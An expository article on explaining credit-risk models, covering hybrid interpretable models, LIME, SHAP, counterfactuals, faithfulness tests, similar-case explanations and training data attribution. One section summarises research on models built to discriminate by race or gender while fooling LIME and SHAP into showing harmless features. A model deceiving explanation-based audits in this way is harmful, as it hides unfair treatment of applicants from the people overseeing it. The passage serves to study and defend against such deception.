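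These results don't support the hope that officers would avoid 65 more defaults just because they could read the model, but they don't rule it out either. The participants were not property experts, and they all used versions of one model. More importantly, the people who could not see the coefficients had AI-only support, meaning a prediction without an explanation. The experiments therefore don't test the bank's choice, which is between a readable model and a black box with explanations.

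### Letting a readable model decide what it can

The bank can use different models for different applicants. In Wang and Lin's design, a short set of rules decides the applications it covers, and the black box decides the rest. Researchers call this a hybrid interpretable model. Wang and Lin call the share of cases decided by the rules the model's transparency, and they choose rules by weighing few errors, short rules and high transparency.

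In their income example, one of two rules predicts low earnings for anyone with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The two rules together classify 71.6% of cases.

Plotting accuracy against transparency gives a curve that runs from the black box alone, at 0%, to a fully readable model, at 100%. These are some of the points that they report:

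| Task | Decided by the readable part | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0% | AdaBoost (a black box) | 85.6% |
| Income | 39.0% | Linear model, then AdaBoost | 86.1% |
| Income | 71.6% | Two rules, then AdaBoost | 85.0% |
| Income | 100% | Decision tree | 85.0% |
| Delinquency | 0% | XGBoost (a black box) | 90.4% |
| Delinquency | 80.0% | Two rules, then XGBoost | 90.6% |
| Delinquency | 100% | Best tree or rule list | 88.6% |

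The income curve stays almost flat up to about 50% transparency. The delinquency curve stays level up to 80% and then drops. The small rise to 90.6% accuracy amounts to about two of the 805 test cases. On the coupon and police data, accuracy falls steadily from the start as transparency increases.

On the income data, the hybrid with two rules and a black box is no more accurate than a decision tree used alone. The hybrid's rules are shorter, but a bank whose officers can read a tree with up to 29 leaves would have no reason to keep the black box for this task.

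Wang and Lin take a finished black box and fit rules around it. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, also tried the reverse order. They first found the best rules that cover a user-chosen share of cases, then trained the black box with extra weight on the remaining cases. The extra weight raised accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 points, but too much could cause overfitting when few cases remained. They also derived a theoretical "sweet spot", a level of transparency at which a hybrid could beat the black box alone. The derivation rests on a loose bound, and they advise finding the best level by experiment.

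Heile and colleagues replace the rules with a series of small decision trees, each of which decides most of the cases it receives and passes the rest to the next. The black box receives only the cases that the last tree cannot decide. They report matching the accuracy of large tree-based black boxes while one or a few small trees decide most cases. They also found that the black box's error rate on the cases passed to it can be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the cases it keeps. If the bank uses such a design, it should tell officers how accurate the black box is on the cases that reach it, because its overall accuracy would be misleading. Only those cases still need a post-hoc explanation.

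The division can treat groups unequally. Suppose the bank's rules decide 75% of applications from long-term residents but only 30% from recent arrivals. The nurse would probably get a decision that nobody can read, while most long-term residents would get a rule. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, 2026) measure this inequality as the largest difference between groups in the share of cases that the readable part decides, which is 45 percentage points in this example. They tested four hybrid methods on three public datasets and found substantial differences, mainly where both parts of the model handled many cases. For methods that search exhaustively for the best rules, limiting the difference during training reduced it considerably with little loss of accuracy.

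## Explaining the model: feature scores, rules and counterfactuals

If the bank keeps its black-box model, an officer can ask several questions about how the model reached its result for the nurse, and each requires a different kind of explanation.

### Fitting a simple model near one application

LIME rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to a single case. To explain the nurse's 62% with it, a developer takes four steps:

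1. Generate several thousand variations on his application, for example with lower debts or more months in the job.
2. Run the black box on each variation and record the predicted risk.
3. Give each variation a weight that is larger the closer it is to the real application.
4. Choose a handful of features and fit a linear model to the black box's predictions, using those weights.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, slightly simplified, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

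Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, z runs over the variations and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the real application, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The officer can learn from the coefficients which small changes to this application would move the prediction most.

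The answer depends on σ. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for debts up to 10,000 and 50% above that. For an applicant who owes 9,000, debt has no effect if the variations range from 8,500 to 9,500, but a large effect if they range from 4,000 to 14,000. Morales and colleagues point out that users have to choose σ by judging whether the explanations look coherent. This is a poor criterion because it favours explanations that match what the user already believes.

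Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model reproduces the black box's predictions on the variations, and showing the user the result. If the linear model is off by 15 points on average, the officer should ignore its coefficients.

### Sharing a prediction among the features

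*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains why a particular prediction differs from the average one. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between the two predictions as the winnings.

The calculation starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time, recording how much each changes the prediction. Because the order matters, it then averages over all possible orders. The score of feature i is

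φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a model predicts default risk using only loan size and debt. For one applicant, it predicts 0.30 when neither is known, 0.20 given only loan size, 0.50 given only debt and 0.60 given both.

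| Order | Loan size adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size, then debt | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 |
| Debt, then loan size | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
| Average | 0 | +0.30 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the average prediction add up to the actual prediction, here 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.60. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are known, its score doesn't fall.

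The scores in the table are correct, but loan size gets the same zero as a feature the model ignores. Loan size lowered the risk by 10 points when debt was unknown and raised it by 10 once debt was known. The officer knows the debt, so she needs the second figure. If she takes the zero to mean the amount is irrelevant, she may not think of offering a different amount.

The bank can avoid this by showing the interaction separately. On their own, loan size lowers the prediction by 0.10 and debt raises it by 0.20, which brings it to 0.40. The interaction adds the other 0.20. SHAP splits that 0.20 equally between the two features, which cancels the −0.10 for loan size and raises debt's score from 0.20 to 0.30. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so the bank could show only the largest interactions.

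With 20 features there are over a million sets S, so Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, samples some of them and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression. It is in effect LIME with weights that yield Shapley values. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the software usually fills the gaps with values from other loans, as if the features were independent. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's predictions for them then influence the scores.

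The scores also depend on the comparison group, or baseline. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose each month in a job lowers the risk by half a point. If the average borrower has been in his job for 50 months, the nurse's 8 months add 0.5 × 42 = 21 points. Compared with recent arrivals, who average 20 months, the same 8 months add 6 points. Both figures are correct, but the officer cannot interpret either unless the chart shows which comparison group was used.

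### Summarising the whole model

An officer may also want to know what the model relies on in general. The usual method is to average the absolute values of each feature's SHAP scores over many applications. If the signs were kept, a feature that adds 10 points for half the applicants and subtracts 10 for the rest would average zero.

Such a ranking can miss effects on small groups. If short residence adds 30 points for the 1% of applicants who are recent arrivals and nothing for anyone else, its average effect is 0.3 points, so it will appear near the bottom. The ranking helps the bank decide whether to approve the model, but the officer learns little from it about the nurse.

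Surrogate rules are another kind of summary. A developer trains a small decision tree to predict the black box's decisions, rather than whether borrowers repaid, and turns its branches into rules such as "if the applicant has two late payments and less than a year in the job, the model predicts default". Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how accurately such a tree imitates the black box. The officer can see from the rules which combinations of features usually lead to a refusal.

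Rudin's objection that the officer doesn't know where the copy is wrong applies fully here, and relying on overall fidelity can make the problem worse. A tree that agrees with the black box on 92% of all applications might agree on only half of those from recent arrivals. Since these are 1% of all applications, this would lower the overall figure by less than half a percentage point. The bank should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group.

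### Finding a small change that flips the prediction

To tell the nurse what would have got him the loan, the officer needs a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats the search for one as an optimisation problem. The developer looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real application, y′ is the desired prediction, such as a risk just under the bank's limit, and d measures the distance between the two applications. The developer raises λ until the altered application gets close enough to y′. The suggested distance is

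d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

which divides each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. This distance tends to produce changes to only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

Suppose the nurse would be approved if he had been in his job for two years instead of eight months, or if he asked for a loan of 9,000 instead of 15,000. If the median absolute deviations are 20 months and 5,000, the distances are 16/20 = 0.8 and 6,000/5,000 = 1.2, so the search returns the longer time in the job because its distance is smaller. But he would have to wait sixteen months to make that change, while he could ask for a smaller loan today. The bank can hold features like time in the job fixed, or start the search from several random points and show more than one solution.

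A badly chosen distance can produce counterfactuals with impossible values. The 2017 paper used a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With an unweighted distance, some counterfactuals included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, and fractional values for race. After the researchers changed the distance and allowed only the two valid values for race, most of the changes were to the exam score, but the search also changed the race of both black students in the examples to white. This shows that the model's predictions for those two students depended on race, although a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

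A counterfactual shows only how the model behaves, so the officer may find it most useful as a prompt to check the file. If the outcome depends on a few months in the job, she can confirm the start date with the hospital.

### Unstable and conflicting scores

LIME varies the application at random, so a second run on the same application can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook sources of uncertainty in LIME. A developer can run LIME or Kernel SHAP 20 times with different random seeds and count how often each feature ranks in the top three. If late payments rank there in 19 runs, the officer can take that position seriously, but if they do so in only 11, the developer should increase the number of samples or drop the ranking.

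A related check measures how much an explanation changes when the input is altered slightly. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the average and largest change in the explanation. A large change isn't always a fault, because if the model itself treats 11 and 12 months in a job very differently, a faithful explanation has to change too.

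Different explanation methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The explanations differed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on the COMPAS data with 7, possibly because more features can be ranked in more ways.

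The feature-agreement figures for COMPAS make agreement look stronger than it is. They compare the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so agreement can't fall below 60%, and two random lists would agree on 71% on average. A bank that runs this check should compare its result with the figure for random lists.

When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such disagreements, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't need resolving, because the methods measure different things and both are correct. For an applicant who owes 15,000 in the example with a jump at 10,000, LIME with a small σ gives debt no weight, because small changes to it have no effect, while SHAP gives it a positive score, because his risk is above average.

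Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be unfaithful to the model, since they can share an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Officers would then see fewer conflicting charts, but agreement is weaker evidence that the charts are right when the model has been trained to produce it.

### Testing faithfulness

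If an explanation ranks features correctly, removing the top ones should change the prediction a lot. A bank can test this as follows:

1. Draw 500 test applications and compute the explanation for each.
2. In each application, replace the three features that most support the prediction with values from a randomly drawn past loan. Repeat this 100 times and average the model's scores for the outcome it originally predicted.
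3. Subtract that average from the original score. The difference is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a larger one is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with three features chosen at random. If the top three don't produce a clearly larger fall, the ranking contains little information about the model.

Keeping the top three features and replacing the rest gives a companion measure, sufficiency. Here a small fall is better, because it means the three features were enough to support the prediction.

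A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between each fall in the model's output and the fall that the scores imply. The two-feature example shows how much the result depends on what the tester removes. The table compares SHAP with feature ablation, a simpler method that scores each feature by how far the output falls when only that feature is removed.

| Removed | Actual fall | Fall implied by SHAP | Fall implied by ablation |
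|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Ablation is perfect if the test removes one feature at a time, but far off if it removes both together. SHAP is perfect only in the second case.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about the model, and that what it should claim depends on the setting. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Their reasoning also applies to the officer's screen. If she will take "late payments added 17 points" to mean that the risk would be 45% without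 them, the bank should remove only late payments and test what the model then predicts.

This argument is persuasive and fits the state of the field. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) found still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. *DeepFaith* (2025) uses ten faithfulness measures in one framework for training an explainer. A bank that adopted such an explainer would need a different test to check it, because a method trained on a measure will tend to do well on that measure.

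Some tests of feature scores are too easy to pass. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to make them add up pass trivially. SHAP scores would still pass if someone moved 10 points from late payments to savings. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures how often changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one. This test is quick to run, but it doesn't check the order of the features in between.

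Akter et al. (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that the choice of baseline, replacement values or removal order can change the outcome of such tests, and that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a test can unfairly penalise one method if it removes more information for that method than for another. Retraining the model without the top features would avoid unrealistic inputs, but it would test a different model from the one the bank uses.

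A bank also can't assume that an accurate model's explanations are sound. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets and found that models with better predictive performance did not always have better explanations. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, so the bank has to run its tests on its own loans.

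### Models built to look innocent

All these checks rely on nobody trying to deceive the bank. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided by race or gender alone on real cases, while their LIME and SHAP explanations mostly pointed to harmless features. The deception was possible because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. It worked on three datasets, including one of German loan applicants, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

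The bank's own developers have little reason to do this, but the seller of a secret model might. Comparing the model's decisions for different groups on real applications is a better check than any chart, because a deceptive model still treats real applicants unfairly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* also recommends using large-scale statistics, rather than explanations of single decisions, to find systematic bias.

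### Proving what a model will do

LIME and SHAP estimate a model's behaviour from a sample of inputs, while the logic-based method of Morales and colleagues proves results about it. They use a solver to check whether any input within a small distance of the case would get a different prediction. If none would, they increase the distance by 1% and check again. When the solver finds such an input, that input is the counterfactual, and the previous check proves that no change smaller than the previous distance would flip the prediction.

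They tried this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. One measure of cell shape, which LIME and SHAP both ranked as highly important, often changed by only a tiny amount in the counterfactuals. They advise doctors to measure such features very accurately, as the officer might check a start date. That goes a little too far, because a counterfactual can change several features together. In their printed example, seven measurements change, and a small error in one of them might not flip the prediction.

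Another logic-based method finds facts that are sufficient for the prediction. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. To find one for the nurse, a developer fixes all the nurse's features, then frees one, such as savings. If the solver proves that no amount of savings would change the prediction, savings stay free. Otherwise the developer fixes them again. The developer then tests each remaining feature in the same way. The officer might then see "eight months in the job, two late payments and these debts are enough for the model to predict default". One application can have several such explanations. The guarantee also covers combinations of values that no real applicant could have, so an explanation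 may include more features than real cases require.

Proofs take a lot of computation. The forest in the breast cancer experiment had only ten decision trees, each at most ten levels deep, and Morales and colleagues tried no other dataset and ran no user study. *FAME* (2026) reports that exact methods become intractable on large neural networks. It uses approximations that keep the guarantee, and claims the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image network, on a standard set of small pictures. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports results that are often orders of magnitude better than those of earlier tools, but leaves convolutional networks, which are common for images, to future work. A lender's model has far fewer inputs than an image network, so proofs may be feasible for it, but a bank would have to time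 the solver on its own model before promising officers an answer while the applicant waits.

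## Explaining by example: similar cases, prototypes and influential training data

The officer may care more about what happened to borrowers like the nurse than about how the model uses his inputs. The bank can show her records of some of those borrowers, but a developer first has to decide what makes borrowers similar.

### Finding the nearest past cases

Comparing applications field by field is the obvious approach, but it often works badly. A field with no bearing on repayment can count as much as late payments do, and the result depends on whether the file gives savings in units or in thousands. A neural network offers another basis for comparison. Before it reaches its output, it computes a set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which combine the input fields in ways that helped it predict default during training. The developer can compare cases by these numbers:

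1. Run all the past loans through the trained network and store the activations of its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
2. Do the same for the nurse's application.
3. Compute the distance between the nurse and each past loan, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², where aᵢ and bᵢ are their values for activation i.
4. Show the officer the closest few loans and how each of them ended.

*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes an early version of this approach, a 1999 medical system that predicted deaths from pneumonia and retrieved the patients whose cases produced the most similar activations in the network.

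Even ten cases give only a rough estimate of the default rate. If six of the ten nearest borrowers defaulted, the 95% interval for the rate among such borrowers runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to confirm or refute the model's 62%. The developer should also draw the cases from loans that the network did not train on, if the bank has enough. A network often separates defaulters from other borrowers more cleanly in its training data than among new applicants, so the outcomes of training cases can make its predictions look too reliable.

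### Weighting each activation by what it contributes

Two borrowers can have similar activations but get different predictions, because the network gives some activations much more weight than others. Kenny and Keane addressed this problem in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019). A twin-system pairs a neural network with a case-based reasoner that uses the same dataset. A case-based reasoner is a program that handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. The network makes the prediction, and the reasoner explains it with past cases, using information from the network about which features matter.

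Keane and Kenny found 21 systems in the literature that already paired them, the oldest from 1999. In the mid-2000s, about a decade before LIME, an Irish group fitted a local linear model like LIME's and used its coefficients to weight the search for similar cases.

Kenny and Keane's method multiplies each activation by the weight connecting it to the predicted class, then compares cases by these products, which they call contributions. Suppose a network has only two activations, whose weights towards "default" are 3 and 0.1.

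| | Activations | Contributions | Distance from the nurse by activation | Distance from the nurse by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 2) | (6, 0.2) | | |
| Case A | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Case B | (1, 2) | (3, 0.2) | 1 | 3 |

Case B is closer to the nurse by activation, but case A is closer by contribution. The contributions add up to 6.2 for the nurse, 6.0 for A and 3.2 for B. If the network predicts default for any total above 4, it would decline the nurse and A for almost the same reason but approve B.

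If A repaid, the model was wrong about a case it treats almost exactly like the nurse's, which gives the officer some reason to doubt this prediction. Repayment by B would not be evidence against the model, because the model would have predicted it. But if the second activation reflects something that matters for repayment and the network gives it too little weight, B's record could be a better guide than A's to whether the nurse will repay.

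A bank can use the same idea with other models. deel-ai's *COLE*, a software version of the method, multiplies each input by its attribution score before searching for neighbours. A tree-based model has no activations, but a developer could compare borrowers by their SHAP scores, which already measure each input's contribution to the prediction.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that contributions outperformed the older weighting methods and that the reasoner imitates the network better with them. A bank can check this on its own model. For each of 500 held-out applications, the developer takes a vote among the network's predictions for the ten nearest cases, then counts how often the vote matches the network's prediction for the application. The developer should count approvals and refusals separately, because if the network approves 85% of applicants,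 a vote that was always "repay" would match it 85% of the time.

A high match is evidence that the cases reflect the model, but they may still not improve the officer's decisions. In 2019, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret. Keane, Kenny and colleagues later reported that examples made a network's individual errors seem more reasonable to people, but didn't improve their low opinion of a network that made errors. This is a mixed result for a bank, because an officer who finds an error more reasonable may be less likely to overrule it.

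### Prototypes, atypical cases and near misses

To learn what the model treats as a typical default, an officer needs prototypes rather than the nearest cases. A prototype is a case that represents a large group. A developer can sort the activations of all defaulted loans into, say, five clusters and pick the real loan closest to the centre of each. One prototype might be a borrower with a new job and late payments, and another a borrower with large debts and no savings. Prototypes are useful for training officers and reviewing the model as a whole, but less useful for judging the nurse's application, because five prototypes chosen from thousands of defaults will probably not include a recent arrival.

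Atypical cases are the loans farthest from every prototype. They are mainly useful to developers, who can check whether each one is a data error or a real loan to a type of borrower the bank has rarely served.

A near miss is a past case similar to the nurse's but on the other side of the decision. Researchers call the closest one the nearest unlike neighbour. It might be a hospital employee with nine months in her job and two late payments who repaid in full. The officer can compare the two files and ask what made the difference. Unlike a counterfactual applicant, this borrower has a repayment record. The developer must decide whether "the other side" means a different outcome, which helps the officer learn about lending, or a different prediction, which helps her see where the model's predictions change.

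Near misses can also help build more realistic counterfactuals. A method by Keane and Smyth, which Keane, Kenny and colleagues describe, starts with pairs of past cases that had different outcomes but differ in at most two features. It finds the pair closest to the new applicant and uses the differences between its two cases to alter his application. Every value comes from real data, though the combination may be one that no applicant has had.

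The bank could also show a case that supports the prediction more strongly than the nearest one does. To defend a refusal, it could show a borrower who defaulted even though they had been in their job longer and had fewer late payments than the nurse. Keane and Kenny call these *a fortiori* cases, and they lie between the applicant and the decision boundary. They are persuasive, but the bank can probably find one whether or not the nurse would repay, because there are always some borrowers with good files who default. An officer who sees one should therefore also see a near miss.

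In all these designs, the cases play no part in the prediction, but some networks have prototypes built in. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that extracts representative examples of each class from the training images. It scores a new image's similarity to these examples and adds up the scores to choose a class, so the examples a user sees are ones the model used. But the network still computes similarity from its internal features, so an image can score as similar for reasons that a person would not guess. Such models can also be harder to train than ordinary networks.

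### Similar cases and influential cases

A similar case is one that the model treats like the nurse's, while an influential case is one that changed the model's prediction for him. Methods that look for influential cases are called training data attribution.

The direct way to measure influence is to remove one loan from the training data, retrain the model and see how its prediction for the nurse changes. If training takes one minute, doing this for all 48,000 loans takes 33 days. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It estimates the change in the model's loss on the nurse's case, if the bank removed past loan z, as

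(1/n) × ∇L(nurse)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training loans and L is the loss that training minimises. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on loan z changes as the model's parameters change, so it indicates how strongly that loan pulled on each of them. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how firmly all the loans together hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters once the pull of loan z is gone, and ∇L(nurse) turns that shift into a change for the nurse.

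Nobody yet knows whether the nurse will repay, so the developer has to compute the model's loss on his case as if the predicted outcome were the true one. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text. A positive score then means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training case, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

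An influential loan may look nothing like the nurse's. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang show that the effect of a training case is proportional to its similarity to the new case, adjusted by H⁻¹, times the model's error on the training case. Suppose that loan P has an adjusted similarity of 4 to the nurse's. The borrower defaulted, and the model gives that outcome a probability of 95%, so its error is 0.05. Loan Q has an adjusted similarity of 1. That borrower also defaulted, but the model gives that outcome a probability of 10%, so its error is 0.9. The influence of P is proportional to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and that of Q to 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The less similar loan has more than four times the influence because other training loans already lead the model to predict P's default.

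The adjustment can also favour unexpected cases. Few of the bank's loans went to recent arrivals, so little data constrains how the model treats short residence. A loan to a recently arrived engineer with a large salary and no debts could therefore affect the nurse's prediction more than a loan to another nurse who grew up in the country. A case can even count against a prediction that matches its own outcome. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made it less confident that a test image was a 7.

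For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of digits, the formula's estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the theory assumes a smooth model whose training has reached a single best solution, which is rarely true of a neural network. The formula also needs gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to tree-based models such as XGBoost.

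A developer might also want to know how the prediction would change without all the loans from 2020, when many borrowers had payment holidays. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a large group can move the parameters too far for the influence estimate to stay accurate. They add a correction that brings the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. For a single question of this kind, however, the bank can retrain the model without those loans.

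### What developers want from attribution

Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* and found that they did not use attribution because it was not well known. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, from an overlapping team, also draws on ten interviews from 2023, with people who build or use models in areas such as health care, human resources and telecommunications. The developers among them spent much of their time on data problems, such as missing entries and wrong labels. Most of those who only used a model had little interest in its training data or no time to look into it. A loan officer also only uses the model, so these findings suggest showing influential cases to its developers instead.

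The team then surveyed 31 developers in 2024. Each worked through two scenarios with a mock-up of a debugging tool, one about a bird-identification app and one about credit scoring. They saw a wrong prediction and chose what they wanted to know about the training data:

- **The change to consider.** Giving a case ten times its weight got 39% of choices, removing it 38% and changing its label 23%.
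- **The measure of the effect.** The loss got 48%, and the rest split evenly between the probability of the true class and that of the predicted class.
- **The number of training cases to see, from one to ten.** Ten got 64%, and nobody chose one or two.

Only the preference for ten cases was statistically significant. Since ten was the maximum, the survey can't show whether developers would have wanted more. It does suggest that much research has concentrated on the wrong question, because no developer chose the combination used in the standard definition of influence, the change in loss after removing a single case.

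Developers' comments suggest that their other choices varied partly because they suspected different problems. A developer who suspected a wrong label wanted to change it, while one who thought the data lacked variety wanted to add more, which no ranking of existing cases can do directly. The study measured preferences in a mock-up, so it does not show whether any of these settings would have helped developers fix the errors.

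### Tracing the output of large language models

A user of a large language model may want to know where a statement came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest passages in an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. For one open model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

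The system is fast because it only looks for identical text. In tests on 98 conversations, another language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer, and does not support the answer's claims. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the matching web page and judge the source, but the model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that word it differently.

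Influence functions are meant to identify which training examples caused an output, but they are much harder to run at this scale. Researchers have been reducing the computation they require. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) replaces the gradient calculation for each query with two ordinary runs of the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model once towards a generated answer and once away from it, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two versions.

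*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test whether influence estimates are right. Researchers can retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the estimates predict the new outputs, or they can check whether known supporting texts rank highest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the texts.

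In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of the test in which they knew the supporting texts. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, because the removed sentences were probably responsible for those correct answers. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

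For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% did. For facts, the best result was 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these may be real influences, since a model can learn to guess "France" from how often the word appears. The low figures don't prove that the method picked the wrong sentences, but a user looking for the source of a fact usually won't find it.

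*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution's distinctive contribution is explanation, and that its value depends on whether it improves decisions about training data. By that standard, attribution is of little use to a bank that buys a language model to summarise applicants' letters, because the bank doesn't choose the training data. Attribution also requires access to that data, which sellers often keep secret.

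### Checking the cases before officers see them

A bank that shows past loans to its officers faces four problems, and a developer can test for each of them.

The network can group borrowers together for a bad reason. Suppose the bank changed its application form in 2021 and the version number is still in the data. The network might place the nurse close to other people just because they used the same version of the form. To test this, the developer can change only the version number in the nurse's application and search again. If most of the ten nearest cases change, the similarity depends on the form version, and the developer should remove that field and retrain the model.

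Where data are sparse, even the nearest case may be far away, but the search still returns ten past loans, and an officer will naturally assume that they are comparable. To set a limit, the developer measures the distance from each past loan to its nearest neighbour. If the distance from the nurse to the nearest case is greater than 95% of these, the screen should show that the bank has no close precedent. This check can miss differences that have little effect on the network. If length of residence is one of them, the nurse may be close to many long-term residents. The officer should therefore also see how many of the ten cases are recent arrivals, which will often be none.

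Some past cases have the wrong outcome on record, perhaps because a borrower's payments went to another account. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images looked like 6s but were labeled 0. Anyone who saw them could tell that the prediction was doubtful. But a loan officer can't spot a wrong outcome by reading the file, so the bank has to check its records. A case with a wrong label often has a large training error, which also tends to make it influential. The developer can pick the 200 loans that the model fits worst and 200 random ones, and have staff compare them with the payment history. If the wrong outcomes are concentrated in the first group, staff should go on to check the loans with the next-largest errors.

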